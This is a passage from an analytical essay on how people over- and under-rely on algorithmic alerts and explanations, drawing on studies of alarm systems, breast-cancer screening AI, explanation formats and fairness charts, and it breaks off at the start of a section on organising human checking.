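Base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common a condition is, can make the disappointment worse. Von Felten and colleagues describe earlier research in which patients and physicians mistook the share of ill people that a test catches for the chance that a person who tests positive is ill. A doctor who made this mistake would expect about 883 of the 981 alerts to be true. She would at first act on all of them, which is the right policy, but she would do so because she overestimated how many were true, and she would probably feel misled within a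 few weeks.

### Alerts and silence

In 2004, Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways users respond to an alert system. Compliance means acting when the system raises an alert, and reliance on silence means taking the absence of an alert as an all-clear. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, say that compliance should follow the positive predictive value and reliance on silence should follow the negative predictive value, which is the share of unflagged cases that are truly negative. The calculator's negative predictive value is 99.9%, so a patient without an alert has a 0.1% chance of cancer, far below the threshold.

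A doctor can reasonably doubt a cancer-risk calculator when it gives an alert and trust it when it gives none. If its makers lower the level of risk that triggers an alert, it will usually produce more false alarms and miss fewer cancers, so she should trust its alerts less and its negative results more.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006, published as a journal article in 2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether the two responses are independent. They asked 32 students to track a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. In half of 80 short trials, the gauge went outside its safe range and the student had to press a key. Some students had no aid, while others had one that announced these failures and was either perfect or right 60% of the time. One imperfect aid caught every failure but raised 32 false alarms, and the other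 raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told students which kind of error to expect.

Students whose aid missed some failures responded to its alerts in about 0.4 seconds, as quickly as students whose aid was perfect. They also noticed 95% of the failures the aid missed, so they were evidently watching the gauge when the aid was silent. The misses had weakened their reliance on the aid's silence but not their compliance with its alerts, as Meyer's distinction between the two predicts.

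False alarms hurt performance more. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, while students with no aid took 0.91 seconds to respond to the same failures. The students who got false alarms still went along with 35% of them. They also tracked the target much less accurately than students with the perfect aid, even before any alert had sounded. Dixon and colleagues conclude that these students were watching the gauge when the aid was silent, even though this aid never missed a failure and so gave them no reason to.

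Another possible explanation is that students looked at the gauge early to prepare for an alert. The aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials and was wrong in 32 of them, so they could expect to have to judge an alert within seconds. Dixon and colleagues considered this idea but pointed out that students who had prepared should have responded faster, and these students were the slowest of all. With an aid that is silent in nine cases out of ten, like the cancer calculator, people would have less reason to prepare and might rely more on its silence.

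### Why false alarms weaken trust in silence

Wiczorek and colleagues avoided such extreme systems. They showed 60 students blurred grids of digits, half of which contained a 3, and asked whether each grid did. Before each grid, a red or green light showed a computer's verdict. For some students, the green light was right 90% of the time and the red light either 75% or 95%. For others, the red light was right 90% of the time and the green light's accuracy varied.

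The accuracy of the green light had no significant effect on how students responded to red, although with about 15 students in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest effect. The accuracy of the red light did have a large effect on how students responded to green. When red was right only 75% of the time, they stopped using the green light to decide that a grid was clear, even though green was still right 90% of the time. In all four groups, students would have distinguished the grids better by following the lights than they did by combining the lights with their own judgment.

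*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014) reports the same pattern for response times, but not for self-reported confidence. The results suggest that false alarms can change people's behavior without affecting how confident they feel.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more than misses and come to see the whole system as error-prone. That may be true of many workplaces, where nobody reports the misses. It explains the experiment with coloured lights less well, because students saw every verdict and learned after each trial whether they had been right.

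People may instead fear missing something, so any doubt about the system makes them look again when it indicates that nothing is wrong. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, tested this with 72 students and a similar search task. Students could give up two points to look at an image again, and they gained ten points for a correct final answer or lost ten for a wrong one. The researchers told half of them that they were screening for cancer and the other half that they were sorting two types of tissue.

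When students thought they were screening for cancer and the system often raised false alarms, they frequently rechecked both its alerts and its all-clears. Students who thought they were sorting tissue rechecked the same system's results much less. Both groups were scored the same way, so the mention of cancer alone seems to have made students treat a miss as more serious. The result only just reached statistical significance, with 12 students in each group. If it is right, people apply their own sense of how serious each error is, even when the task's rules weigh the errors differently. However, Vicente and Matute's participants mostly copied false positives and false negatives at similar rates.

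More false alarms do not always make people perform worse. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots steer while an alert system warned them of other aircraft. Twelve pilots used a system with equal numbers of false alarms and misses, and another twelve used one with four false alarms for every miss. The second group was much better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic and steered more accurately.

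The predictive values help to explain why. In the simpler version of the two systems, alerts were right slightly less often in the second system than in the first (72% of the time, down from 78%), but silence was right noticeably more often (82%, up from 71%). However, Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the size of the improvement, and they warn against expecting it where most alerts are false, as with the cancer calculator.

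A system can also display an all-clear instead of displaying nothing when it finds no problem. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) asked 152 volunteers to look for cancers in breast X-rays, 10% of which contained one. Volunteers missed more cancers when a computer labelled every image, for example as "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Absent", than when it displayed a message only for suspected cancers. The two conditions were separate experiments, so differences between the volunteers may explain part of this result. The all-clear was wrong for ten of the 190 images that received it, or 5.3%. If a miss were 20 times as bad as a false alarm, that error rate would be too high for volunteers to rely on the all-clear.

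### How accurate an aid has to be

Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated how accurate an aid must be before people do better with it than without it. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies and scored each by whether the aid had significantly helped or harmed performance. Their fitted line crossed from harm to benefit at 70% accuracy, with a margin of error from 63% to 77%. The evidence for this threshold is weak, though designers might take it as a minimum standard.

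*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, repeated the analysis using the size of each effect. It found a similar figure, 65%, but with a margin from 39% to 72%. Only two of its 12 studies contained any harmful effects, and both came from one research group that used similar tasks. Without those two studies, there would have been no crossing point to estimate. The report also found no reliable link between an aid's positive predictive value and how much it helped.

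Accuracy is also a poor measure when the condition is rare. The cancer calculator gives the right answer for 9,099 of 10,000 patients, or 91%. A program that never raised an alert would be right for 99% but miss every cancer. Rein and colleagues found the same problem with software that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. Its accuracy was above the 65% mark when they counted the absence of a warning for aircraft in no danger as a correct answer, and below it when they did not.

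The negative predictive value has a similar weakness, since it would be 99% for the program that never raised an alert. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes a study of breast-screening software in which the value was 99.8% at one alert level and 99.9% at another. At the first level, about 20 of every 10,000 women given an all-clear have cancer, compared with about 10 at the second, although the two percentages look almost the same.

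### Looking for something that is hardly ever there

People miss rare things more often than common ones, even without a computer's advice. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, secretly added 50 X-rays with breast cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the images the radiologists saw showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 images, half of which showed cancer, in a laboratory session they knew was a study, and missed 12% of the same cancers.

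The laboratory and the clinic differed in more than the number of cancers, but the researchers doubt that motivation explains the gap, since the radiologists believed real patients were at stake only in the clinic. The false alarm rate moved in the opposite direction, rising from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, which suggests that radiologists demanded stronger evidence when cancer was rare.

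The threshold formula supports some of this demand for stronger evidence. If a faint shadow has a 30% chance of being cancer when half the images show cancer, it has only a 0.4% chance when 1% do. Had the radiologists behaved in the clinic as they did in the laboratory, then among 10,000 women with 100 cancers, they would have found 18 more cancers and raised 693 more false alarms, or about 39 for each extra cancer found. That would be worthwhile if a miss were 50 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it were 20 times as bad. However, the difference in false alarms may be due to chance. If the true rates were equal, the radiologists would have missed more cancers in the clinic without raising fewer false alarms.

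The tendency is hard to correct by making people search for longer. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several failed attempts, including forced delays and feedback about which parts of an image a person had not yet looked at. They had more success when they added images with known targets to the task and told people afterwards where each target was. Their later experiments suggest that this worked because it made targets seem more common than they were, and that it helped only with targets that resembled the added ones.

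### When a system exaggerates a rare disease

An algorithm can also be wrong about how common a condition is. If some conditions are far more common than others in its training data, which is called class imbalance, it tends to predict the common ones too often. Von Felten and colleagues built two programs to distinguish colds, influenza and dengue fever. They trained one on equal numbers of each and the other on data in which 90% of cases were dengue.

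Forty-six people in Britain then diagnosed fictitious patients before and after seeing each program's advice. The researchers selected 30 right and 30 wrong answers from each program, so both appeared to be 50% accurate and differed only in the diseases they favoured.

| | Balanced program | Dengue-heavy program |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 55% | 12% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 58% | 75% |

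People were better at resisting the dengue-heavy program's errors, but they also rejected nearly all its useful advice. This looks like a cry-wolf effect for a single diagnosis. Still, compared with the balanced program, the dengue-heavy program's advice doubled the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold, and as the session went on they chose dengue more often even before seeing the advice.

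These results are hard to interpret as errors, because the researchers told participants that dengue was very rare in Europe but showed them patients among whom it was common. Someone who used the stated base rate to reject a dengue diagnosis would often have been wrong according to the study's answers. Someone who chose dengue more often over time may have been neglecting the base rate or have decided that these patients were not typical Europeans. A test with a realistic proportion of dengue patients would need thousands of cases, which may be why the researchers did not run one.

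### How expectations push a case across the threshold

A user's expectations matter most when they move a case from one side of the threshold to the other. The calculator raises an alert for 90% of ill patients and 9% of healthy ones, so an alert multiplies the odds of cancer by ten. For an average patient in the clinic, the odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, which is the 9.2% chance given earlier. If a doctor thinks a man has a 0.2% chance of cancer, the alert raises this to 2%, which is below the threshold, so she should dismiss the alert.

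She is right if he has a lower risk than other patients, for instance because he is 25. But she may be assuming he is fine only because nearly all her patients are. The 9.2% already accounts for how rare cancer is, so a doctor who discounts an alert for that reason counts the rarity twice. In this example, she dismisses the alert if her initial estimate of his risk is below 0.5%. An error of less than one percentage point in estimating a patient's initial risk can therefore lead to the more harmful mistake.

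A Swedish breast-screening trial may show this happening. Two radiologists and an AI system each examined the X-rays of 54,991 women. A group of radiologists then discussed every case that any of the three had flagged and decided whom to recall, according to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the group recalled 14.2% of women whom only one radiologist had flagged, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. It recalled 4.6% of women whom only the AI had flagged, and 22% of those recalled had cancer.

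For every 1,000 flags, those from a single radiologist led to 142 recalls and about five detected cancers, while those from the AI alone led to 46 recalls and about ten detected cancers. When only the AI had flagged a woman, two radiologists had already seen nothing wrong, so the group had some reason to expect a false alarm.

The figures do not prove that the group was too strict with the AI, because anyone who recalls only the most suspicious cases will find cancer in a larger share of them. The relevant measure is the chance of cancer in the least suspicious woman the group recalled, which should be about the same whoever flagged her. An average of 22% against 3.4% suggests that the group required stronger suspicion when the AI had flagged a woman, but the averages could differ this much if the AI's flags included a few obvious cancers and few borderline cases. AuntMinnie reports that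 the researchers planned to count the cancers that later appeared among the women the group did not recall, which would be a better test.

### Screening and accusation

In a criminal investigation, a false positive is worse than a false negative. Suppose that accusing an innocent person is 20 times as bad as failing to accuse a guilty one. The threshold for an accusation is then a probability of guilt of 20/21, or 95.2%. If a system flagged criminals with the same error rates as the cancer calculator, the opposite policy would be appropriate for the same 981 alerts.

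| Policy | Cost if a miss is 20 times as bad | Cost if a false alarm is 20 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Act on every alert | 1,091 | 17,830 |
| Dismiss half the alerts at random | about 1,546 | about 8,965 |
| Ignore every alert | 2,000 | 100 |

A doctor does most harm when she expects a patient to be well, whereas a detective does most harm when he expects a suspect to be guilty. An alert that multiplies the odds by ten takes a suspect past 95.2% only if the detective already thinks there is at least a two in three chance that the person is guilty. If the other evidence supports a 10% chance, the alert should raise it to 53%, which is far too low for an arrest. But a detective who has convinced himself that the chance is 70% will end at 96% and feel justified in making an arrest. The wrongful arrests that followed facial-recognition matches fit this pattern, although nobody knows what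 the officers believed beforehand.

However, each action needs its own threshold, rather than one threshold for the whole system. Checking a suspect's alibi does an innocent person little harm, so a detective can reasonably do it even when guilt is unlikely, but an arrest needs far stronger evidence. In medicine, a 9.2% chance of cancer justifies a referral but not an operation. People go wrong when they treat an alert that justifies only an alibi check or a referral as grounds for an arrest or an operation.

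### Who sets the costs

The person who makes the decision is often not harmed by either kind of error. If a doctor refers too many patients, the patients lose time and the specialist's waiting list grows, and if she refers too few, some patients die. She may refer more because she worries about being sued for a missed case, or fewer because she worries that colleagues will complain about needless referrals. A judge who can be blamed only for releasing someone has a lower threshold for detention than a defendant would choose.

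Few organisations state how many false alarms they would accept to avoid a miss, but their decisions imply a minimum. If a screening service recalls women above some level of risk, that level can be no higher than the average risk of the women it recalls. In *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, 0.5% of the women whom radiologists recalled had cancer. If the radiologists applied a threshold consistently, they treated a miss as at least 199 times as bad as a false alarm. With the AI-supported reading that Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes, the share was 3.9%, which implies a ratio of at least 25. In a Swedish trial summarised in *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, the share was 28.3% with AI support, which implies a ratio of at least 2.5.

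These minimums are compatible with all three services having the same values, because the Swedish one may also recall some women at very low risk. But the services would probably not all give the same answer if asked how much a false alarm matters. The judgment applied to a woman therefore depends on where she lives, and probably nobody has told her what it is.

Software can change that judgment without anyone discussing it. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* reports a test on 2,257 women whom radiologists had recalled. At one setting, an AI system would have prevented 30% of the false recalls, but the share of cancers found would have fallen from 96.7% to 91.1%. That is roughly 600 women spared a false alarm and 17 more cancers missed, or about 35 false alarms avoided for each additional miss. The setting is an improvement if a missed cancer is considered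 20 times as bad as a false alarm, but a mistake if it is considered 50 times as bad. A hospital could truthfully say that the setting reduced false recalls by 30% without mentioning that it had accepted more missed cancers in exchange.

Better systems can avoid some of these trade-offs. In the Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it, while the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. The increase in cancers found fell just short of statistical significance. A gain of this kind is an improvement however the two errors are weighted, whereas changing the alert level only trades one error for the other.

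The harm from an error can also depend on what people do afterwards. Patterson and Kunar cite research in which women who had a false alarm were distressed and more likely to delay or miss their next screening. Some false alarms may therefore lead to missed cancers years later, so a service that counts a false alarm only as a wasted appointment will set its threshold too low.

*The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) proposes designing AI advisers around each organisation's costs, including the time experts spend resolving disagreements with the AI. The system would withhold advice that is not worth the interruption. This would reduce needless alerts, but the organisation's own costs would determine which advice is worth giving. A hospital that pays for its doctors' time but not for its patients' later treatment could end up with a system that withholds advice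 more often than patients would want.

The choice of baseline can determine which error looks worse. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a study of a chatbot for community health workers, argues that over-reliance is the more serious problem because a worker who accepts a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. If she rejects a correct answer, she falls back on her training and her supervisors, so the patient is no worse off than before the chatbot existed.

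The argument holds when existing care is good and the chatbot's advice leads to risky actions. It fails for the cancer calculator, where the worst outcome comes from rejecting a correct alert. A patient whose doctor dismisses that alert is also no worse off than before the calculator existed, but he will die of a cancer the calculator had found.

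## Whether explanations correct or deepen these biases

A doctor who sees only a score and an alert has to accept or reject them as a whole. If she could also see what produced the score, she might notice that it depends on an outdated blood test, or on a symptom she had overlooked. Designers add explanations hoping that people will follow correct outputs and reject wrong ones.

For the 58-year-old man with a score of 30%, the calculator could explain itself in several ways:

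| Type of explanation | What the doctor might see |
|---|---|
| Important features | Weight loss added 20 points to the score, and age added 5 |
| Counterfactual | With a stable weight, his score would have been 10% |
| Similar examples | Two earlier patients like him, with their scores and final diagnoses |
| Highlighted image region (heatmap) | A coloured patch on his chest X-ray |
| Confidence figure | A likely range of 20% to 40% |
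| Written reasons | A paragraph on why his symptoms suggest cancer |

A program typically produces a chart of important features by changing the model's inputs and recording how the output changes. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues point out in *Unveiling the hidden layer* that the chart only approximates what the model does, so it can be incomplete or misleading. Even an accurate chart describes the model rather than the patient. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) note in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* that such a chart shows how a model uses each fact, but a person looking for an error must also know how much each fact should count.

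An explanation can help people tell right outputs from wrong ones only if it tends to look different when the output is wrong. Suppose a system's advice is right 80% of the time, and its explanations seem convincing for 90% of the right advice and 75% of the wrong advice. In 100 cases, convincing explanations will accompany 72 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so advice with a convincing explanation is right 83% of the time, only three points above the system's overall rate. A reader who feels much surer after a convincing explanation has gained more confidence than the evidence supports.

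### Explanations as persuasion

People may treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the advice is good. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which advice influenced people more when it came with an explanation, but good explanations had no more influence than poor ones.

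Matschak and colleagues tested whether people take an explanation as evidence of competence. They asked 200 people online to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, with advice from an AI. The researchers had altered the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time. About half the participants also saw a chart of the features behind each piece of advice, and they found the AI more transparent. People who found it more transparent also tended to think it more competent and hold it more responsible for the outcome. People who held those beliefs more strongly tended to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one more often.

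The researchers conclude that explanations can lead to over-reliance in this way. However, they varied only the explanation, and the later links are correlations. Someone who already trusts an AI may call it both transparent and competent because of that trust. Matschak and colleagues' correlations imply that people with explanations each made about 0.3 more harmful switches over the 12 cars, and about 0.1 more helpful ones. Either difference could be due to chance. The study therefore offers a plausible account of how explanations persuade, but only weak evidence that these explanations did harm.

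Explaining an AI's advice does not always make it more influential. Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor saw 16 cases, which came with no advice, the doses that other doctors had chosen, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses and a list of the features behind them. Compared with no advice, the AI's suggestion shifted the prescribed fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without the explanation and 85 with it.

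The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained suggestions, so a hospital could not use a satisfaction survey to tell which doctors the explanations had influenced. The experiment also does not show whether explanations helped doctors reject bad advice, because experts do not agree on the right dose for such patients.

### When an explanation meets a first opinion

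Chen and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud as they used an AI's advice, which gives a closer view of how people read explanations. Most participants had experience with machine learning. Some used census details to guess whether a person earned more than $50,000, and others used an online biography to guess a person's profession. Each participant judged 16 cases alone and then judged the same cases with the AI, which was correct on ten of them.

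For half the cases, participants saw which features had counted for and against the AI's answer. For the other half, they saw the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, with the AI's answer and the true answer for each.

People who felt sure of an answer and saw that the AI agreed decided quickly, sometimes without looking at the explanation. An explanation they haven't read can hardly correct them when they and the AI are both wrong. People who felt sure and saw that the AI disagreed tended to discount the AI. For example, one participant who knew something about truck drivers' pay said they would ignore the prediction.

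Participants who were unsure read the explanations most closely, but they often accepted the AI's answer unless they found something clearly wrong. One said a chart "doesn't seem unbelievable to me" and deferred to the AI. Another saw medical words highlighted under the prediction "professor", decided the person could be a professor of medicine, and accepted the prediction.

In 18 cases, people who saw feature charts switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. In eight of these cases they admitted they had little idea of the answer, and in six they agreed with the explanation. In the other four they disagreed with the explanation but followed the AI anyway.

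The next table combines the two tasks and shows how often people ended with the right answer.

| AI's answer | Person's first answer | Right at the end, with feature charts | Right at the end, with similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 13 of 31 | 24 of 38 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 of 47 | 10 of 40 |
| Right | Right | 89 of 95 | 88 of 88 |
| Right | Wrong | 25 of 35 | 26 of 42 |

When the person and the AI had both been wrong, people reached the right answer in 10 of 40 instances with similar cases, but in only 3 of 47 with feature charts. Overall, people were right 71% of the time with similar cases and 62.5% with feature charts. The AI's own accuracy was also 62.5%.

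Chen and colleagues say that feature charts increased over-reliance, but their baseline was people working alone. No participant saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so the answer itself may have caused the errors. The comparison between the two explanation formats is sounder because every participant used both, although the sample is small.

The study's counts suggest that similar cases helped mostly by showing participants the AI's past mistakes. In 23 cases, participants could see that the AI had been wrong about both of the similar people. Its new answer was wrong in all 23, and participants got 20 of them right. In the other 55 cases where the AI was wrong, they got 14 right, or 25%, compared with 21% for feature charts. This signal would appear less often with a more accurate system, which would rarely be wrong about both similar people.

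### What the reviews found

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias.

In one study, 92 radiologists read breast X-rays with an AI's help. Heatmaps improved their accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest of the image. However, the groups did not differ significantly overall. In another study, 41 people screened chemotherapy prescriptions with four types of explanation, none of which significantly improved their ability to detect wrong advice.

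Making explanations shorter or longer may not correct these biases. Among 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, very simple explanations were the most misleading when the AI was wrong. In a study of 1,403 people selecting job candidates, complex explanations increased mental effort and made the information harder to use.

Romeo and Conti looked specifically for studies of automation bias and over-reliance, so their review is better evidence of how explanations fail than of how often they do. Haag (2026) estimated the average effect in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* by pooling 33 experiments in which people chose between set answers. The results are in standardised units, which are the difference in average accuracy divided by the typical spread between people.

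| Comparison | Average gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

Most of the benefit came from the advice. Explanations added 0.09, which would amount to one percentage point of accuracy if people's accuracy typically varied by about 11 points. The gain was largest, at 0.28, in the studies most open to bias, such as those that did not describe how they assigned people to groups. When Haag left these out, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. No type of explanation did reliably better than the others. Feature charts added 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, with widely overlapping intervals.

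Even a real gain of one point would not show that explanations had exposed any errors. In the earlier example, the doctor and the more accurate system disagree in 38 cases, of which the system is right in 24 and the doctor in 14. Suppose explanations persuade her to adopt the system's answer in 60% of disagreements instead of 50%, whether or not it is right. She gains 2.4 right answers and loses 1.4, so her accuracy rises by one point although she is no better at recognising a wrong output.

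If an explanation persuaded someone to follow a system less accurate than she is, her decisions would get worse. Researchers have to report results separately for right and wrong outputs to distinguish persuasion from error detection, as Chen and colleagues did.

### Explaining biased advice

An explanation could also warn people that a system treats one group worse than another. *It's only fair when I think it's fair* (Zipperling, Deck and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 280 lay people. Half decided whether applicants should get credit, and half predicted whether convicts would reoffend. In the credit task, one version of the AI approved 40% of men and 40% of women, while a biased version approved 60% of men and 20% of women. Both versions were 80% accurate. Some participants also saw a chart of how much the model relied on each feature overall.

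The charts did not significantly change how fair people thought the AI was. They roughly doubled the odds that people would override its recommendations in the credit task, but had no such effect in the reoffending task. The main analysis pools the fair and biased versions of the AI, so people in the credit task may have overridden fair recommendations more often too, not only biased ones.

People also rated the AI as fairer, and overrode it less, when its approval rates for men and women were similar to their own. Some of the difference in overriding would occur even if people ignored the AI, because a person whose decisions already resemble the AI's will disagree with it less often. The fairness ratings are therefore better evidence that people judge a system's fairness by comparing its decisions with their own, much as they judge its accuracy.

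What an explanation leaves out can also affect bias. Zipperling and colleagues cite an experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) in which highlighting only the task-related words in applicants' profiles led people to rely on the AI in ways that reinforced stereotypes. Advice may look neutral if nothing on the screen refers to gender.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans without legal training to grant or deny parole to fictitious candidates. Participants worked alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of how strongly the AI favoured one ethnic group. The AI was right half the time, and the researchers generated the charts at random, with half showing high bias and half showing low bias.

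Participants agreed with 58.9% of plain recommendations and 56.6% of those with a chart. The difference was not significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of nearly seven percentage points to a small rise. The overall rate could also hide a useful response, because if people followed the AI more after a low-bias chart and less after a high-bias one, the two changes would cancel out. Comparing agreement under the two kinds of chart would have been a better test.

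Daish and colleagues nevertheless report that decisions became fairer. They measured the gap between each participant's accuracy for black and white candidates, regardless of which was higher. But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the charts, and such gaps shrink as the number of decisions grows. The last column below shows the average gap that chance alone would produce if a person were right 60% of the time for both groups.

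| Condition | Decisions per person | Average racial gap found | Gap expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 27 points |
| With AI | 16 | 16.7 points | 19 points |
| With AI and fairness chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 14 points |

The gaps are no larger than a completely unbiased person would produce. Daish and colleagues say their earlier simulation found no significant distortion from the unequal numbers, but this calculation suggests that those numbers could explain the whole improvement. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that fairness charts made people fairer or less reliant on the AI.

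### Explanations that make errors cheap to find

Some explanations may still be useful. Romeo and Conti review work with 731 people by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who argue that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the ease of accepting the AI's answer. If they are right, explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make checking easy enough, especially when the task itself is hard.

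Participants in the study solved mazes, which show why some explanations are easier to check than others. If a computer only tells a person which exit is right, she has to solve the whole maze to check. If it also draws its route, she can see whether the line crosses a wall. A doctor can't check a chart showing that weight loss added 20 points in the same way, because she doesn't know how many points it should have added.

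In the earlier example, checking a score saved the doctor £1.50 on average but took £5 of her time. If the screen showed the date of each blood test beside the score, she might be able to check using only £1 of her time and still catch three in four errors, so checking would be in her own interest. A feature chart that also took £1 of her time to read but revealed only one error in ten would save her 20p, so she would have good reason to ignore it.

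Romeo and Conti contrast this with experiments by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in which measures that forced people to think reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, although people liked the measures less. The two findings are compatible, because the effort of comparing an answer with the evidence can reveal an error, while deciphering a chart may leave less time for that comparison.

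### Evidence for and against

A system can also present the evidence both for and against its conclusion. For the man with a 30% score, the screen might list weight loss and age as evidence for cancer, and a normal blood count as evidence against it. A one-sided list is a poor test of a conclusion because a program can usually find something to support it. Tiredness, for instance, is evidence for both cancer and depression. If the screen showed both sides, a doctor who expects depression would at least see the evidence against her opinion.

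The feature charts in Chen and colleagues' study already showed evidence in both directions, and the balance between the two sides helped indicate whether the AI was wrong. The AI was wrong in 41 of 64 cases (64%) when the sides were nearly equal, and in 37 of 144 (26%) when one clearly outweighed the other. Yet people hardly used this information, and few mentioned the balance. When the AI was wrong, they ended with the right answer in 22% of the nearly balanced cases and 19% of the others.

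Showing both sides is therefore not enough if readers have to add up a dozen bars themselves. A sentence such as "the evidence is nearly balanced, and the system is often wrong in such cases" might work better, but this study did not test that. It also did not compare a two-sided display with a one-sided one, and the case for a two-sided format still rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. The counterfactual explanations in Haag's review come fairly close to a case against the output, since they show what would have changed it, but on average they did not help.

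### Explaining an alert and an all-clear

Different outputs may need different explanations. When a missed cancer is much worse than a needless referral, a doctor needs protection from dismissing a true alert and from trusting a false all-clear. The table lists what an explanation of each output could show her and how far research supports it.

| Output | What to show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Facts that would justify dismissing it | Inference |
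| Alert | The share of such alerts that prove false | Experiments have tested overall error rates, but not rates for each kind of alert |
| All-clear | What the system did not examine | Inference |
| All-clear | How often the system misses a case | Inference, with the same partial support from tests of overall error rates |
| Either | The system's answers on similar cases, with the true answers | Tested by Chen and colleagues with 26 people |

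In the clinic described earlier, 9.2% of flagged patients had cancer and the referral threshold was 4.8%. A fact therefore justifies dismissing an alert only if it is at least twice as common among false alarms as among true alerts.

Suppose the records show a recent infection, which can disturb blood results, in 30% of patients with false alarms and 5% of those with true alerts. Then only 1.7% of flagged patients with an infection have cancer. Dismissing their alerts would avoid 267 needless referrals and miss four or five cancers, lowering the total cost from 1,091 to 914. But if 20% of patients with true alerts had an infection, rather than 5%, then 6.3% of flagged patients with an infection would have cancer, and dismissing their alerts would raise the total cost to 1,184.

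The infection would seem to the doctor an equally good reason to dismiss the alert in both situations. Listing possible reasons for dismissal without further information could therefore do harm, especially if she is busy and hopes to avoid a referral. The screen should show the remaining risk of cancer beside each reason, for example "recent infection: about 2% of such patients have cancer".

"Nine in ten of these alerts are false" is true and would prepare the doctor for a run of clear results, but it also sounds like advice to ignore the alerts. The message should add that about one in eleven flagged patients has cancer, and that this is enough to justify a referral.

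All-clears are harder to explain than alerts because they give the reader nothing to inspect. A heatmap can mark the part of an image that caused an alert, but it cannot mark a tumour that the system failed to detect. Romeo and Conti report that, in experiments by Matzen and colleagues (2024), people had more difficulty noticing when an AI missed a target than when it raised a false alarm.

A list of reassuring features may make this worse. If nobody entered the man's weight, a chart that lists only his normal blood count and lack of pain could make the result look complete. If the chart also showed "Weight change: not entered", the doctor would know to ask about it.

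Such a gap can change what the doctor should do even when the risk is low. The calculator missed 10 cancers among 9,019 patients without an alert, or about one in 900. If a tenth of these patients had no recent blood test, and half of the missed cancers were among them, the risk for patients without a test would be about 0.55%, compared with 0.06% for the rest. Neither risk is high enough to justify a referral. But if a needless blood test is a fiftieth as bad as a needless referral, and the test would find the cancer, it is worth ordering whenever the risk is above 0.1%. The doctor should then test the patients who had no recent blood test, but not the others.

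Explaining every all-clear could still lead people to miss more problems. Patterson and Kunar's volunteers missed more cancers when a computer labelled clear images as well as suspicious ones, and an explanation under each all-clear might reassure people in the same way. Showing a message only when something important is missing may be safer, but researchers would have to test that too.

When an alert could lead to an accusation, a false alarm is worse than a miss, so an alert needs a fuller explanation than the absence of one. A detective who receives a facial-recognition match should see how many innocent people such a search is likely to return, and which evidence unrelated to appearance, such as an alibi or fingerprints, nobody has checked yet. Showing the matching eyes and jawline would only repeat the resemblance that produced the match.

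## How to organise human checking of algorithmic results

Even a good explanation helps only if someone reads it, and few organisations have time to examine every result. They have to decide which cases to check, who checks them and what the checker sees first. They may be tempted to review only the cases where a person and a system disagree, because one of them must be wrong.

Suppose a doctor and a system answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions about patients. She is right on 70%, the system is right on 80%, and both are wrong on the same 150.

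| | System right | System wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
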